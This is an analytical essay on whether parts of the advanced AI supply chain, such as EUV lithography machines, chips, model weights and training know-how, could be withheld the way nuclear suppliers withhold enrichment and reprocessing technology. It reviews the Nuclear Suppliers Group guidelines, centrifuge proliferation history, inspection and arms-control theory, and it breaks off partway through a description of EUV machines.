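# Which advanced AI components could be withheld as enrichment and reprocessing technology is

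## What enrichment and reprocessing are, and how suppliers withhold them

Enrichment and reprocessing are the two steps in making and handling nuclear fuel that can also yield material for a bomb. Since the 1970s, nuclear exporters have sold reactors and fuel to much of the world while withholding the means to do either. Advanced artificial intelligence (AI) poses a similar problem. Governments want its benefits to spread, and some already restrict exports of the chips it runs on, but it is unclear whether they could withhold any part of it as they withhold enrichment plants.

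Withholding an item here means refusing to transfer it, or transferring it only under conditions that stop the recipient from copying it. A supplier is a state, or a company subject to its law, that can export the item.

### The two sensitive steps

Natural uranium is almost all uranium-238. Only about 0.7 per cent is uranium-235, the isotope that readily sustains a chain reaction. Enrichment raises that share to a few per cent for most reactor fuel and about 90 per cent for a weapon. The usual machine is the gas centrifuge, a fast-spinning cylinder that drives the heavier isotope towards its wall. One centrifuge separates very little, so a plant links thousands in cascades. The machines that make reactor fuel can also make weapons uranium, with more passes or different piping.

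Reprocessing starts with fuel that has been used in a reactor, where some of its uranium-238 has absorbed neutrons and turned into plutonium. The plutonium stays in the intensely radioactive spent fuel until a chemical plant dissolves the fuel and separates the plutonium and leftover uranium from the waste. Both can be reused in reactors, but the plutonium can also be used in a bomb. A bomb needs only a relatively small amount of it (Viski 2012, *The Revised Nuclear Suppliers Group Guidelines*).

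A state that runs its reactors on imported fuel needs neither enrichment nor reprocessing. The uranium it receives is not enriched enough for a weapon, and the plutonium its reactors produce stays in the spent fuel because it has no plant to extract it. This allowed suppliers to share nuclear power while withholding both technologies. McGoldrick (2011), in *Limiting Transfers of Enrichment and Reprocessing Technology*, found little evidence that a decision to build power reactors makes a state more likely to seek weapons. McGoldrick, a former US negotiator of nuclear cooperation agreements, also observed that most states with nuclear power pursue neither technology, since building the plants makes little economic sense for a state with few reactors. Those that did pursue them had a mix of reasons, including doubts about foreign fuel supplies, national prestige, a powerful nuclear bureaucracy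 and, in some cases, a weapons programme.

McGoldrick's first concern is that a state with a stock of highly enriched uranium or separated plutonium could make a weapon within a short time. It could do most of the preparation lawfully, because the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT) lets a party own enrichment and reprocessing plants and withdraw on three months' notice. Inspections offer limited reassurance, since reprocessing plants are difficult and costly to inspect and secret centrifuge plants are hard to find.

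### From India's test to the suppliers' guidelines

Under Article III.2 of the NPT, which entered into force in 1970, parties may supply nuclear material, and equipment specially designed to process or produce it, to states without nuclear weapons only under safeguards. Safeguards are the accounting and inspection that the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) carries out. A group of exporting states, the Zangger Committee, then listed the items the rule covered, including enrichment and reprocessing equipment. According to the committee's history in the NPT Briefing Book's *Export Controls* (2026), this became known as the "trigger list" because exporting anything on it triggers safeguards. But the treaty rule only set conditions on sales, so a supplier that insisted on safeguards could sell a reprocessing plant to almost anyone.

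In 1974 India exploded a nuclear device. McGoldrick notes that India had produced the material for it using facilities and materials that Canada and the United States had supplied under peaceful-use agreements. The following year Canada, France, Japan, the Soviet Union, the United Kingdom, the United States and West Germany began holding meetings in London, which grew into the Nuclear Suppliers Group. Exporters had meanwhile been negotiating sales of enrichment or reprocessing technology to countries such as South Korea, Pakistan and Brazil. Under American pressure, France announced in December 1976 that it would approve no further exports of reprocessing plants, and West Germany did the same in June 1977.

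The group published its guidelines through the IAEA in 1978 as INFCIRC/254. Suppliers were to "exercise restraint" in transferring sensitive plants. If they did transfer one, they should encourage the recipient to accept supplier involvement or multinational participation in place of a purely national facility. A recipient of enrichment technology should agree not to enrich above 20 per cent without the supplier's consent. If the recipient built another plant of the same type within an agreed period, that plant also had to come under safeguards, to prevent copying out of the inspectors' sight. The group dropped this last rule in 1992, when it began to require safeguards on all of a recipient's nuclear activities.

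"Restraint" had no definition, so each supplier could decide what it meant. That changed after 2003, when it emerged that a smuggling network had passed enrichment technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea. President George W. Bush proposed that suppliers refuse to sell either technology to any state without full-scale, functioning plants of its own. Hibbs (2011) records in *New Global Rules for Sensitive Nuclear Trade* that virtually every other member objected. By 2008 the United States had given way and the group was drafting criteria instead of a ban. The group adopted the criteria in June 2011, once South Africa, the last holdout, agreed.

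As far as the published record shows, those criteria still apply. According to a presentation by the Nuclear Suppliers Group (2026), the newest revision of the guidelines' first part is Rev.15, which the IAEA issued on 21 April 2026 and which incorporates decisions from 2023 to 2025. In the same presentation, paragraph 6 still covers sensitive exports and paragraph 7 enrichment, and the only change listed from the 2025 meeting concerns a piece of dual-use equipment. The account below follows the group's July 2023 wording of the two paragraphs, which matches in substance the older and widely cited Rev.12, the IAEA's *Communication Received from the Permanent Mission of the Czech Republic* (2013).

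### What paragraphs 6 and 7 require

Paragraph 6 of the Nuclear Suppliers Group's *Guidelines for Nuclear Transfers* (2023) applies to both technologies. Suppliers should not authorise a transfer of enrichment or reprocessing facilities, equipment or technology unless the recipient meets at least these conditions:

- It is a party to the NPT and in full compliance with it.
- It is not the subject of an IAEA report or board decision over a serious breach of its safeguards agreement, and the IAEA is able to apply that agreement.
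- It adheres to the group's guidelines and has reported to the UN Security Council that it has effective export controls of its own.
- It has an agreement with the supplier's government that rules out explosive use, keeps safeguards in place permanently and covers any retransfer.
- It has committed itself to agreed standards of physical protection.
- It has committed itself to IAEA safety standards and adheres to the international safety conventions.

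The recipient also needs a comprehensive safeguards agreement and an Additional Protocol, which gives inspectors more scope to look for undeclared activity. Until the recipient has a protocol, a regional accounting arrangement may substitute for it. Hibbs explains that the group wrote this exception for Argentina and Brazil, which had a joint inspection agency but had not signed a protocol. The group still prefers, as it did in 1978, that suppliers be involved in the plants or that the plants be multinational.

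Suppliers may refuse a plant to a state that meets every condition, because the list is a minimum and they may also weigh "any relevant factors" at their national discretion.

Paragraph 7 adds rules for enrichment alone. Suppliers should seek a legally binding undertaking that neither the transferred plant nor any other plant based on its technology will produce uranium enriched above 20 per cent. They should also try to design the plant so that it cannot enrich beyond that level. The 2011 text omits the older text's clause allowing higher enrichment with the supplier's consent.

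The 20 per cent cap is a legal threshold that does little to physically prevent further enrichment. If a plant starts with natural uranium and leaves 0.3 per cent uranium-235 in its waste stream, reaching 4 per cent takes about two thirds of the separative work (the standard measure of enrichment effort) needed to reach 90 per cent, and reaching 20 per cent takes about nine tenths. A state that has enriched to 20 per cent therefore has little work left if it breaks its promise. This is why the second half of paragraph 7, on knowledge, arguably matters more than the cap.

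For any enrichment method already proven on a significant scale by the end of 2008, suppliers should avoid, "as far as practicable", transferring the enabling design and manufacturing technology. They should also seek the recipient's agreement to accept the equipment, or a whole working plant, under conditions that do not permit or enable replication. The recipient still gets what it needs for regulation and safe operation. Partners may develop a newer method together, but the restriction takes effect before anyone deploys a prototype.

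Reprocessing has no counterpart to these rules, likely in part because less of the technology was still secret. McGoldrick notes that governments declassified reprocessing technology many years ago, while centrifuge technology remains classified.

The Nuclear Suppliers Group's guidelines are worded with "should" and "seek", and they are not legally binding, according to the group's own history, which the IAEA circulated as *Communication Received from the Permanent Mission of the Argentine Republic* (2026). Each of the 48 participating governments writes the guidelines into national law and decides its own licence applications. The group coordinates these decisions through a "no undercut" policy. According to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, a member that refuses an export tells the others so that they can refuse it as well. Any change to the guidelines needs unanimous consent.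 The group's technical experts also discuss removing items from the control lists when they have become too widely available to control, according to VCDNP's *The Nuclear Suppliers Group* (2025).

### Degrees of withholding

Under these arrangements, a supplier can respond in four ways to a state that asks for enrichment or reprocessing technology. The responses differ in how much the recipient ends up holding.

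The simplest way for suppliers to withhold the technology is to refuse to export it. In practice, the United States has exported no technology that its law classes as sensitive, and its statutes provide for cutting off aid to countries that transfer or receive enrichment or reprocessing technology. Other suppliers have mostly done the same without a formal ban, and Viski found no country that had gained either capability through open imports from a supplier since the group began.

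A supplier can also withhold the technology but sell the product. A state that wants nuclear electricity needs fuel, and under paragraph 12 of the guidelines, suppliers should help recipients get it from the international market. But a buyer that fears being cut off has a legitimate reason to build its own plant. Several governments have tried to remove that reason by creating reserves. McGoldrick reports that by 2011 Russia had set aside 120 tons of low-enriched uranium at Angarsk in Siberia, for release at the IAEA's request if the market fails. The IAEA's board had approved the agency's own fuel bank, and the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a private American organisation, had pledged $50 million towards it. The United States was also blending down up to 17 tons of weapons-grade and other highly enriched uranium for a reserve. Only the American reserve required customers to refrain from enriching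 and reprocessing at home. Russia also took back spent fuel from some customers, which removed the plutonium it contained from their territory.

Black-box transfer gives the recipient more. The supplier provides a working plant or machine without the design and manufacturing knowledge needed to reproduce it, so the recipient can run the plant and sell its output but cannot build a second one. Paragraph 7 recommends this arrangement for enrichment, and it was in commercial use before 2011. Urenco, the British, Dutch and German enrichment company, built a centrifuge plant in the United States on black-box terms, and Russia supplied centrifuges to China in the same way. Both recipients already had nuclear weapons, which suggests that suppliers value the black box for protecting trade secrets as well as for preventing proliferation. Having both motives probably makes the arrangement easier to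 maintain.

Conditional transfer gives the recipient the most. It gets the technology and accepts obligations in return: peaceful use, inspection, the 20 per cent cap, and no retransfer without the supplier's consent. If the conditions also bar replication, the supplier is still withholding something. But if they cover only use, the supplier has handed over the knowledge and relies on a promise that inspectors can check but a government can later break. Multinational ownership strengthens that promise, because foreign partners would notice a change of purpose and might resist it. When McGoldrick wrote, though, most multinational enrichment ventures admitted only industrialised states.

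Suppliers can sell a state some nuclear items and withhold others. In 2008 the Nuclear Suppliers Group exempted India, which has never joined the NPT, from its general requirement that buyers have safeguards on all their nuclear activities. This opened the trade in reactors and fuel. Enrichment and reprocessing stayed under paragraphs 6 and 7 of the group's guidelines, which have required NPT membership since 2011, so India is not eligible to buy enrichment or reprocessing plants.

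### The objection from Article IV

Article IV of the NPT affirms the right of its parties to develop nuclear energy for peaceful purposes "without discrimination", and commits them to the "fullest possible exchange" of nuclear goods and information. Viski stresses that the article makes no exception for particular technologies. Enriching uranium to make reactor fuel is a peaceful use. On this reading, the suppliers have agreed among themselves to take back part of what the treaty promised other states in exchange for giving up nuclear weapons.

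Many developing countries in the Non-Aligned Movement hold this view. Iran has long said that it built its own enrichment capability because the suppliers denied it technology and fuel. Members of the group raised the point too, including Turkey, which objected to a draft under which suppliers would have judged a region's stability and whether a recipient had a "credible and coherent rationale" for wanting a plant. The NPT's review conferences have pressed suppliers on this since at least 1990. In its final document, which the NPT Briefing Book reprints, the 2000 conference asked them to ensure that their guidelines do not hamper the development of peaceful nuclear energy.

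The 2011 text answers the objection, at least in form. Paragraph 7 says that all states that meet the criteria in paragraph 6 are eligible for enrichment transfers, and that the special arrangements must be consistent with Article IV and may not abrogate those states' rights. The ban Bush proposed would have permanently divided the world into states that had plants in 2004 and states that did not, whereas any government can in principle satisfy a list of criteria. The black-box rule likewise applies to every new customer. Suppliers can also reply that a right to develop a technology does not obviously oblige any particular country to sell it, a point the group's history touches on when it describes export licensing as the prerogative of every state.

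In practice the concession is smaller. The group deleted the judgements about stability and rationale that Turkey disliked, but Hibbs argues that this changed nothing substantive, because the clause on "any relevant factors" lets suppliers make the same judgements without announcing them. Paragraph 7 also allows partners in joint enrichment enterprises to keep sharing enabling technology with each other, so states that already have the knowledge can continue to exchange it, while a newcomer that meets every criterion can expect, at best, a sealed machine. The text is a decent legal answer to Article IV, but it leaves the inequality between these states roughly unchanged, and any club of AI suppliers would face the same complaint.

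### The AI candidates

A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models at a given time. Making one requires different kinds of equipment and skill, and a supplier might try to withhold any of them.

The chain starts with lithography machines, which print circuit patterns onto silicon. Only the Dutch company ASML sells the extreme-ultraviolet machines needed to make the most advanced chips. Chipmakers use these machines to produce AI chips, which are processors built for training and running large models. Stacks of high-bandwidth memory beside the processors supply them with data. A large AI data centre houses many thousands of these chips, with the power, cooling and networking they need to work together on a single training run. Training produces the model weights, the numbers that make up the finished model. Anyone with the weights and enough chips can run and modify the model.

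With hosted access, the owner runs a trained model on its own computers and customers use it remotely without receiving the weights, much as a reactor operator buys fuel without owning a centrifuge. Training know-how is the methods and practical skill that turn chips and data into a capable model. It is used before and during the training run, and part of it is known only to people who have done such training.

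## The four features that made withholding possible, and how far they held

Suppliers could withhold enrichment and reprocessing because of four features of the technology. Few states had it, and a state that met with a refusal needed years to develop its own. The plants were big enough for outsiders to find and inspect. There also seemed to be a clear line between making reactor fuel and making a bomb. Each feature gives a test for any other component:

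- Few holders: how many suppliers could export the item, or something that does the same job, and could one leak create another supplier?
- Long lead time: if all of them refuse, how long does a determined state need to make its own, or a substitute that is good enough?
- Physical inspectability: can outsiders find the item, and can they tell what its owner is doing with it?
- A clear line between benign and dangerous use: is there a limit that inspectors can measure, and how much work remains for a state that decides to cross it?

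Enrichment had these four features to a lesser degree than people tend to think, and even less so after centrifuges replaced gaseous diffusion, the method used in the huge American plants of the 1940s.

### Few holders

In the early 1970s, centrifuges belonged mainly to nuclear-armed states and their close allies. The United States and the Soviet Union had each worked on them, and in March 1970 the United Kingdom, the Netherlands and West Germany signed the Treaty of Almelo to develop them together. Their industrial partners founded Urenco in 1971, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *Tracking the Technology*.

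Even this small group owed much of its knowledge to one man, Gernot Zippe. Houston Wood, Alexander Glaser and R. Scott Kemp write in Physics Today (2008) that Zippe, an Austrian prisoner of war in the Soviet Union, introduced a reliable bearing for the centrifuge there. American intelligence agents intercepted him after his release in 1956, and he eventually agreed to repeat the work at the University of Virginia. The later American and Urenco centrifuges were developed from his work in Virginia.

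The next transfer was a theft by Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist working for Urenco in the Netherlands, who copied its centrifuge blueprints after India's 1974 test. Back in Pakistan, he used them and his European contacts to build the plant that enriched uranium for the country's first bomb. In the late 1980s he began selling old Pakistani parts and blueprints on the black market. Iran and Libya bought from him. Iraq declined because it feared a sting operation, but several disaffected German engineers helped it build and test a modified Urenco design shortly before the Gulf War of January 1991.

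Acton's *On the Regulation of Dual-Use Nuclear Technology* counts fourteen states running enrichment plants and ten running reprocessing plants as of about 2016, with nine running both. Fewer states owned the designs, since the American and French enrichment plants used Urenco centrifuges on black-box terms. But three of the enriching states (Iran, Pakistan and North Korea) were using technology illicitly acquired from Urenco, and Acton thought Brazil and India might be as well.

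None of this required a supplier to abandon its policy of refusing. Counting sellers is therefore not enough for the test. If one employee can take the designs, a new holder can appear at any time and may be willing to sell.

The one published benchmark for supplier concentration comes from *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2024), by Belfield, a researcher at Cambridge. It reports that each good on the Nuclear Suppliers Group's dual-use list has between 6 and 59 manufacturers worldwide, whereas many steps in the AI supply chain have only one to three companies. Belfield concludes that the AI chain is more concentrated than the one for fissile material.

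Belfield credits the figure to "Doyle 2019". An earlier paper he co-wrote, Sastry and colleagues' *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), also uses the figure and gives the full reference, a 480-page handbook edited by James Doyle, *Nuclear Safeguards, Security, and Nonproliferation*. The reference has no chapter or page number, so it is hard to know how Doyle's contributors defined a manufacturer or when they counted them.

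Belfield's range also applies to goods that are less sensitive than an enrichment plant. The dual-use list covers goods with ordinary industrial uses, such as certain pressure transducers, which can monitor a centrifuge plant but do similar work in other industries. Acton cites an estimate that about 110 states have some ability to make components of this kind. The centrifuge itself is the closer nuclear counterpart to a machine that only one company sells, and it also had few makers. The range is better evidence for the narrower claim that suppliers have maintained a control list even where dozens of firms make some of the goods on it.

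### Long lead time

The early controls assumed that enrichment was a giant undertaking. The model was the gaseous-diffusion plant at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, which pumped uranium gas through porous barriers repeatedly. *Progress in uranium enrichment for weapons* (2025) reproduces Kemp's description of the plant, which had about 12,000 staff at its wartime peak, covered forty-four acres under one roof, and by 1945 used nearly three times as much electricity as Detroit. By the 1960s, Kemp writes, a handful of engineers and a few dozen technicians could build a centrifuge plant able to enrich uranium for one bomb a year. It would fit in a school cafeteria, run on one diesel generator, and might have cost as little as $20 million in 2014.

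Centrifuge plants need far fewer stages than gaseous diffusion plants because each stage separates the isotopes more. The separation factor is the ratio of uranium-235 to uranium-238 in a stage's product divided by the same ratio in its waste. In a diffusion stage it is at most 1.004, so the gas must pass through well over a thousand stages, each with a compressor, to reach weapons grade. In a centrifuge it is 1.2 to 1.5, and Wood, Glaser and Kemp put the number of stages at 30 to 40 even for first-generation machines.

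Kemp's *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes* (2014), the best-known attack on supply controls, examines what this did to lead times. Kemp, a nuclear engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and a former State Department science adviser, studied the history of centrifuge development in twenty countries. He told MIT News in *3 Questions* that the study covered 21 programmes, and that he and his colleagues interviewed technical directors from nearly a dozen nations, including Pakistan and Iran. They also worked out what the centrifuge itself requires. He also drew on once-secret American and British government studies, which he says support the same conclusion.

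Kemp found that nearly all states can build the basic centrifuge of the 1960s without foreign help or materials that export controls could catch. Fourteen countries had acquired centrifuges with what he considered minimal technical and human resources, according to Nextgov's *Curbing Tech Transfers Isn't Stopping Nuclear Proliferation*. The technology had once been a barrier, but in his account that barrier disappeared during the 1970s and 1980s, as ordinary manufacturing became good enough to produce the same machine. Peter Jenkins, summarising the study, adds that the necessary information has long been public and that the tools for a rudimentary machine are unsophisticated.

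According to these findings, the Nuclear Suppliers Group was tightening its guidelines on a technology that a determined state could by then develop for itself. Kemp recommends reducing states' motives for wanting a bomb instead, by easing the security threats they face and making the bomb less of a status symbol. He would still keep the controls. Nextgov reports that he sees a use for them against high-performance centrifuges and other routes to a weapon, and that they can make things harder for governments that already struggle to run a research programme, such as Libya and possibly Iraq.

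Producing a stock of weapons uranium takes more than a working centrifuge, and it costs more. Kemp's figure of $20 million is for a small plant. Acton estimates that developing the technology to enrich uranium on a meaningful scale costs at least a few hundred million dollars, even with stolen designs. That is a lot for a poor country, but not for a government that has decided its survival depends on a bomb.

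Alexander Montgomery, a political scientist at Reed College, argues that the Khan leak lengthened the lead time instead of shortening it. He recounts in *Nonproliferation Implications of the Spread of Emerging Technologies* that Khan stole incomplete and partly wrong plans for a machine that Urenco had already abandoned. The plans did not explain why the designers had chosen particular materials or tolerances. The design was also difficult. Its rotor consisted of several segments joined by flexible bellows, and it had to speed up through the frequencies at which a long tube bends and shakes. A simpler centrifuge has a single short rotor that never reaches those speeds. Pakistan had planned to build the simpler kind but dropped it for Khan's. Kemp estimates that the resulting design took six years to complete, against an average of two for countries that developed the simple machine themselves.

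Khan's customers inherited these problems. Iran recognised that the design was poor but did not test its first centrifuge based on a new design until 2009. The shared parts also exposed the network. American and British intelligence knew by 2000 that Khan was shipping technology to Libya, and in 2003 they tracked a cargo from the factory to the ship *BBC China*, which the authorities then intercepted. What they learned about the equipment later helped sabotage Iran's enrichment. Montgomery calls the net effect of the spread of centrifuges a nonproliferation success.

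That seems too generous. Pakistan did get its bomb from the stolen design, a few years later than it might have. North Korea chose the better of Pakistan's two designs and was probably making the parts itself by 2009. Montgomery accepts that this has added to its stockpile, although its first test, in 2006, used plutonium. It is also unclear whether Iran or Libya would have started developing a simple centrifuge of their own in the 1980s if Khan had not been selling. Still, the delays are well documented and are the strongest evidence that blueprints without experienced people are worth less than they appear.

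Montgomery's broader objection to technological pessimism is that so few states have built nuclear weapons. Nine have them today, while the number that could build them has kept growing. Waltz, the scholar most associated with the view that more nuclear states might be a good thing, described the pace of proliferation as "glacial". Supply controls are one possible explanation, but there are several others:

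- Many governments did not want a bomb enough. Montgomery lists Japan, Switzerland, Sweden, Australia and West Germany as states that explored the option and went no further, and Brazil and Argentina as states whose limited pursuit lacked a clear motive.
- Some wanted one and managed the work badly. Personalist regimes other than military ones seem to seek nuclear weapons more often and succeed less often.
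- Others were content with the capability alone. Kemp thinks most capable states fall into this group, and that they value their economic and security ties with countries such as the United States more than an arsenal.
- Civil nuclear power may simply be a weaker stepping stone than people assume. Miller (2017), in *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation*, takes that position against what he calls the conventional wisdom.

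The small number of nuclear-armed states therefore does little to settle the dispute, because Kemp's claim is about what states can do, and a world full of capable but unmotivated states would look much like the present one. For the same reason, it is poor evidence that export controls work. Better evidence comes from the states that wanted a weapon and could not openly buy what they needed to build one. Pakistan succeeded but took longer, and North Korea built one using plutonium. Iraq and Libya failed, and both had serious organisational problems. In these cases, refusing to supply the technology delayed most determined states by years and stopped only those that also ran their programmes badly.

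Counting the years by which suppliers led can also overstate their advantage, because a state seeking a first bomb did not need to match their best technology. A first bomb takes the same amount of enrichment now as in 1945, so a centrifuge from the 1960s was good enough, even if Urenco's latest was far better. The lead that matters is how long a state would need to obtain the cheapest adequate substitute. That time shrinks as general industry improves, unless the standard of adequacy also rises.

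### Physical inspectability

Inspectors can detect diversion fairly well at a plant they know about. The uranium-235 that enters an enrichment plant as feed must equal the uranium-235 that leaves in the product and the waste, so inspectors take periodic inventories and check the declared shipments against them. A shortfall suggests that the state has diverted some of the material. Acton notes that measurement errors and sampling allow inspectors only statistical confidence, and that the IAEA aims to detect the diversion of 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium or 8 kilograms of plutonium. Critics argue that even a fairly unsophisticated state could make its first weapon with less.

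Inspection of this kind is meant to expose a violation early enough for other governments to respond. It cannot stop anyone directly, but the fear of exposure deters violations. For this to work, outsiders must be able to find the plants, and misuse must take long enough for a warning to be useful. Diffusion met both conditions reasonably well, but the centrifuge meets them poorly.

A diffusion plant gives off about 10,000 watts of heat per square metre, while a typical centrifuge plant uses about 160, roughly as much as a restaurant or canteen. Wood, Glaser and Kemp conclude that infrared imaging cannot distinguish a centrifuge plant from other industrial buildings. Most of the pipes run below atmospheric pressure, so leaks draw air in and very little uranium gas gets out. Instruments can detect the escaped gas only within a few kilometres, so they help only someone who already has a location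 in mind. Iran's programme ran in secret for more than 15 years before non-government sources revealed it in August 2002.

Montgomery is more optimistic about detection. He says that a hall full of centrifuges does produce heat, and that this heat contributed to the probable discovery of a covert North Korean plant at Kangson. The two positions are closer than they sound, since faint heat may help confirm a suspicion even if it is no use for searching a whole country. Purchases are probably the better clue. North Korea ordered aluminium tubes in dimensions that suggested centrifuges, and samples of the tubes later showed traces of highly enriched uranium. But purchases can also mislead, since the aluminium tubes that Iraq ordered were for rocket motors.

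The other weakness is how quickly a centrifuge plant can switch to making weapons-grade uranium. A centrifuge holds only a few grams of gas, and an operator can flush it in less than an hour. Because a cascade has so few stages, it settles quickly into a new pattern of flow. A state that feeds its reactor-grade product back through the same machines can begin making weapons-grade uranium within days. Re-piping the machines into a longer and narrower cascade takes more time but wastes less effort. If the plant is large enough, the material could be ready before other governments agree on a response.

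### A clear line, and how little work lies beyond it

The legal limit on enrichment is an undertaking not to exceed 20 per cent. It has some basis in physics, because uranium above that level can in principle sustain an explosive chain reaction, although Acton says a practical warhead needs at least 80 per cent. Inspectors can measure whether a sample exceeds the limit. But once uranium reaches 20 per cent, little of the work of enriching it to weapons grade remains.

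For a plant that takes in a mass F of feed and produces a mass P of product and W of waste, with uranium-235 fractions f, p and w, the formula is:

separative work = P × V(p) + W × V(w) − F × V(f)

Here V is a function that the physicist Paul Dirac derived to give a value to uranium at each concentration:

V(x) = (2x − 1) × ln[x / (1 − x)]

Suppose a state wants 1 kilogram of uranium enriched to 90 per cent uranium-235. It starts with natural uranium, which is 0.711 per cent uranium-235, and leaves 0.3 per cent in the waste. The feed must contain as much uranium-235 as the product and waste combined, so the state needs about 218 kilograms of feed and discards about 217. V is 1.758 for the product, 5.771 for the waste and 4.869 for the feed. The formula gives about 193 kilogram separative work units (SWU).

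The state can stop enriching partway and hold the uranium at 4 per cent or 20 per cent. The table shows the position at each stopping point, assuming that the waste from the later step has the same concentration of uranium-235 as natural uranium and is reused as feed.

| Starting material | Amount needed for 1 kg at 90 per cent | Work already done | Work still to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural uranium | 218 kg | none | 193 SWU |
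| 4 per cent | 27 kg | 143 SWU (74 per cent) | 50 SWU |
| 20 per cent | 4.6 kg | 177 SWU (92 per cent) | 16 SWU |

That assumption makes these shares higher than the earlier two thirds and nine tenths, which apply if the later step also strips its waste down to 0.3 per cent.

Most of the work in enriching uranium comes early, because that is when most of the uranium-238 is removed. Natural uranium contains about 993 atoms of uranium-238 for every 7 of uranium-235. Enriching it to 4 per cent leaves about 168 atoms of uranium-238 for the same 7, and enriching it to 20 per cent leaves 28. Going from 20 to 90 per cent means removing only about 27 more.

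A plant that needs a year to turn natural uranium into the IAEA's 25 kilograms of uranium-235 at 90 per cent would need roughly three months if it started with about 750 kilograms of material at 4 per cent, and one month if it started with about 130 kilograms at 20 per cent. These figures leave out the days or weeks the operator needs to change the plant over, but they also assume a very small plant. Wood, Glaser and Kemp estimate that a plant built to fuel a single commercial reactor could make enough highly enriched uranium for dozens of weapons a year.

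The cost of such a plant does not reveal a weapons programme either. Importing enriched uranium is usually cheaper, but even if enriching it at home cost three times the market price, nuclear electricity would cost less than 10 per cent more. A government with only peaceful aims might well pay that for a secure supply.

Reprocessing lacks even this narrow distinction. The IAEA treats almost all plutonium as usable in a weapon, whatever reactor it came from, so there is no equivalent of uranium enriched to 4 per cent, which is unusable in a weapon. Once a state has separated the plutonium from its spent fuel, inspectors can only count it and watch where it goes.

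### Why states let the inspectors in

The political scientists Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe argue that governments agreed on nuclear inspections even though peaceful and military uses were unusually hard to tell apart, because something else made inspection tolerable.

Their theory describes a dual-use technology along two dimensions, distinguishability and integration. Distinguishability is how easily an outsider can tell military from civilian activity. It depends on the physical features of the equipment, whether the two uses develop along separate paths, how states deploy the technology, and how fast an owner could convert one use to the other. When distinguishability is low, other states need more information before they can trust an agreement. Integration is how widely the technology is used across the armed forces and the civilian economy. When integration is high, sharing that information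 is more dangerous because inspectors also see things unrelated to the agreement.

An arms control agreement must reveal enough to catch cheating without exposing too much. The two dimensions give four combinations, and Vaynman and Volpe sorted 24 weapons technologies into them. They counted some technologies more than once because those technologies changed over time, which gave 29 cases.

| | Niche | Highly integrated |
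|---|---|---|
| Easy to distinguish | 2 cases, such as long-range missiles after 1970: best prospects | 16 cases, such as warships: agreements possible with limited inspection or none |
| Hard to distinguish | 6 cases, including nuclear technology: agreements possible with intrusive inspection | 5 cases, such as cyber weapons and drones: a "dead zone" |

Missile limits became easier to negotiate once missiles were easier to tell apart from space launchers. In 1964 the United States and the Soviet Union tried to negotiate a freeze on ballistic missiles. Soviet missiles and space launchers used the same boosters and launch sites, so the Americans asked for extensive inspections, and the Soviets refused. By the early 1970s space launchers had grown larger and still flew from well-known open pads, while missiles sat in hardened silos. The United States stopped insisting on inspectors, and the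 two countries signed limits on missiles.

By contrast, three rounds of negotiation on anti-satellite weapons failed between 1978 and 1989. A spacecraft that can dock with a satellite to repair it can also sabotage it, so verification would have required close inspection. By the 1980s, satellites also had so many other military and commercial uses that Washington thought the disclosure from such inspections too risky. Vaynman and Volpe found only one agreement in the whole dead zone, the Biological Weapons Convention, which has serious verification problems.

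They class civilian and military uses of nuclear technology, meaning the capacity to make material for a bomb, as hard to tell apart on every criterion. The same plants serve both purposes, and the path to a weapon overlaps with a peaceful programme until the last stage. A weapons programme can be made to look civilian, and conversion gets faster as the stock of material grows. Governments knew this at the time. A 1963 American intelligence estimate called the early stages of the plutonium route "scarcely distinguishable from a purely peaceful program". In 1967 an American official argued that outsiders could often find nuclear facilities without inspections but usually needed them to learn what went on inside.

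But nuclear technology was also niche. It generated electricity and armed a small part of the military, mostly at isolated sites, and an inspector at a reactor learned almost nothing about a country's tanks or its other industries. In 1967, for example, West German officials worried that the Soviet Union would use IAEA inspectors to steal nuclear trade secrets, but they raised no security concern beyond the civil nuclear programme. They also saw an advantage in letting Moscow confirm that West Germany was not building a bomb.

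The nuclear part of this argument rests on a single regime, and the superpowers also had strong reasons to press other states into the NPT. Vaynman and Volpe did their own coding, and another scholar might draw the boundary between niche and integrated technologies differently. Even so, their theory explains something that the four tests miss when applied one at a time. Inspection compensated for the small difference between making fuel and making a bomb, and states could accept inspection because it revealed little else. If a component is central to a country's economy and armed forces, as Vaynman and Volpe expect AI to be, a similarly small difference between civilian and military use would be much harder to make up for, because the inspections needed to check it would expose far more than the component.

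## Extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines

Extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines print the finest patterns in commercial chipmaking. Only ASML sells them. It supplies chipmakers in Taiwan, South Korea, the United States and elsewhere, but the Dutch government has not let it supply China. EUV machines probably come closer than any other part of the AI supply chain to passing the tests that enrichment plants partly passed.

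### What the machine does

A chipmaker builds a chip in dozens of layers on a silicon disc called a wafer. For each layer, it coats the wafer with a light-sensitive film, and the lithography machine projects a pattern onto the film. Chemicals dissolve either the exposed or the unexposed parts, and other machines then etch or fill the gaps.

How fine the pattern can be depends largely on the wavelength of the light. SemiAnalysis' *The Gaps in the New China Lithography* gives the standard formula, known as the Rayleigh criterion:

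CD = k1 × λ / NA

CD is the size of the smallest feature the machine can print in one exposure, and λ is the wavelength. NA, the numerical aperture, measures how much light the optics collect. The factor k1 depends on the manufacturing process and cannot go below 0.25.

The best older machines, called immersion scanners, use deep-ultraviolet (DUV) light with a wavelength of 193 nanometres (billionths of a metre). Water between the lens and the wafer raises their numerical aperture to 1.35. By the formula, the finest detail they can print in one exposure is about 36 nanometres. EUV light has a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres, so the limit falls to about 10 nanometres even with an aperture of only 0.33.

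An EUV machine exposes a wafer as follows:

1. The light source fires about 50,000 droplets of molten tin a second through a vacuum chamber. One laser pulse flattens each droplet, and a stronger pulse turns it into a plasma so hot that it gives off EUV light. A curved mirror gathers the light into a beam.
2. More mirrors carry the beam to the wafer, because air and glass both absorb EUV light. Each mirror reflects only about 70 per cent of what reaches it, so after ten mirrors less than 3 per cent is left. The mask, which holds the pattern for the layer, is itself a mirror. The optics after it shrink the pattern to a quarter of its size.
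3. The mask and the wafer ride on separate stages, which move in step so that the beam sweeps the whole pattern across the wafer. Because of the fourfold shrinkage, the mask has to travel exactly four times as fast as the wafer.
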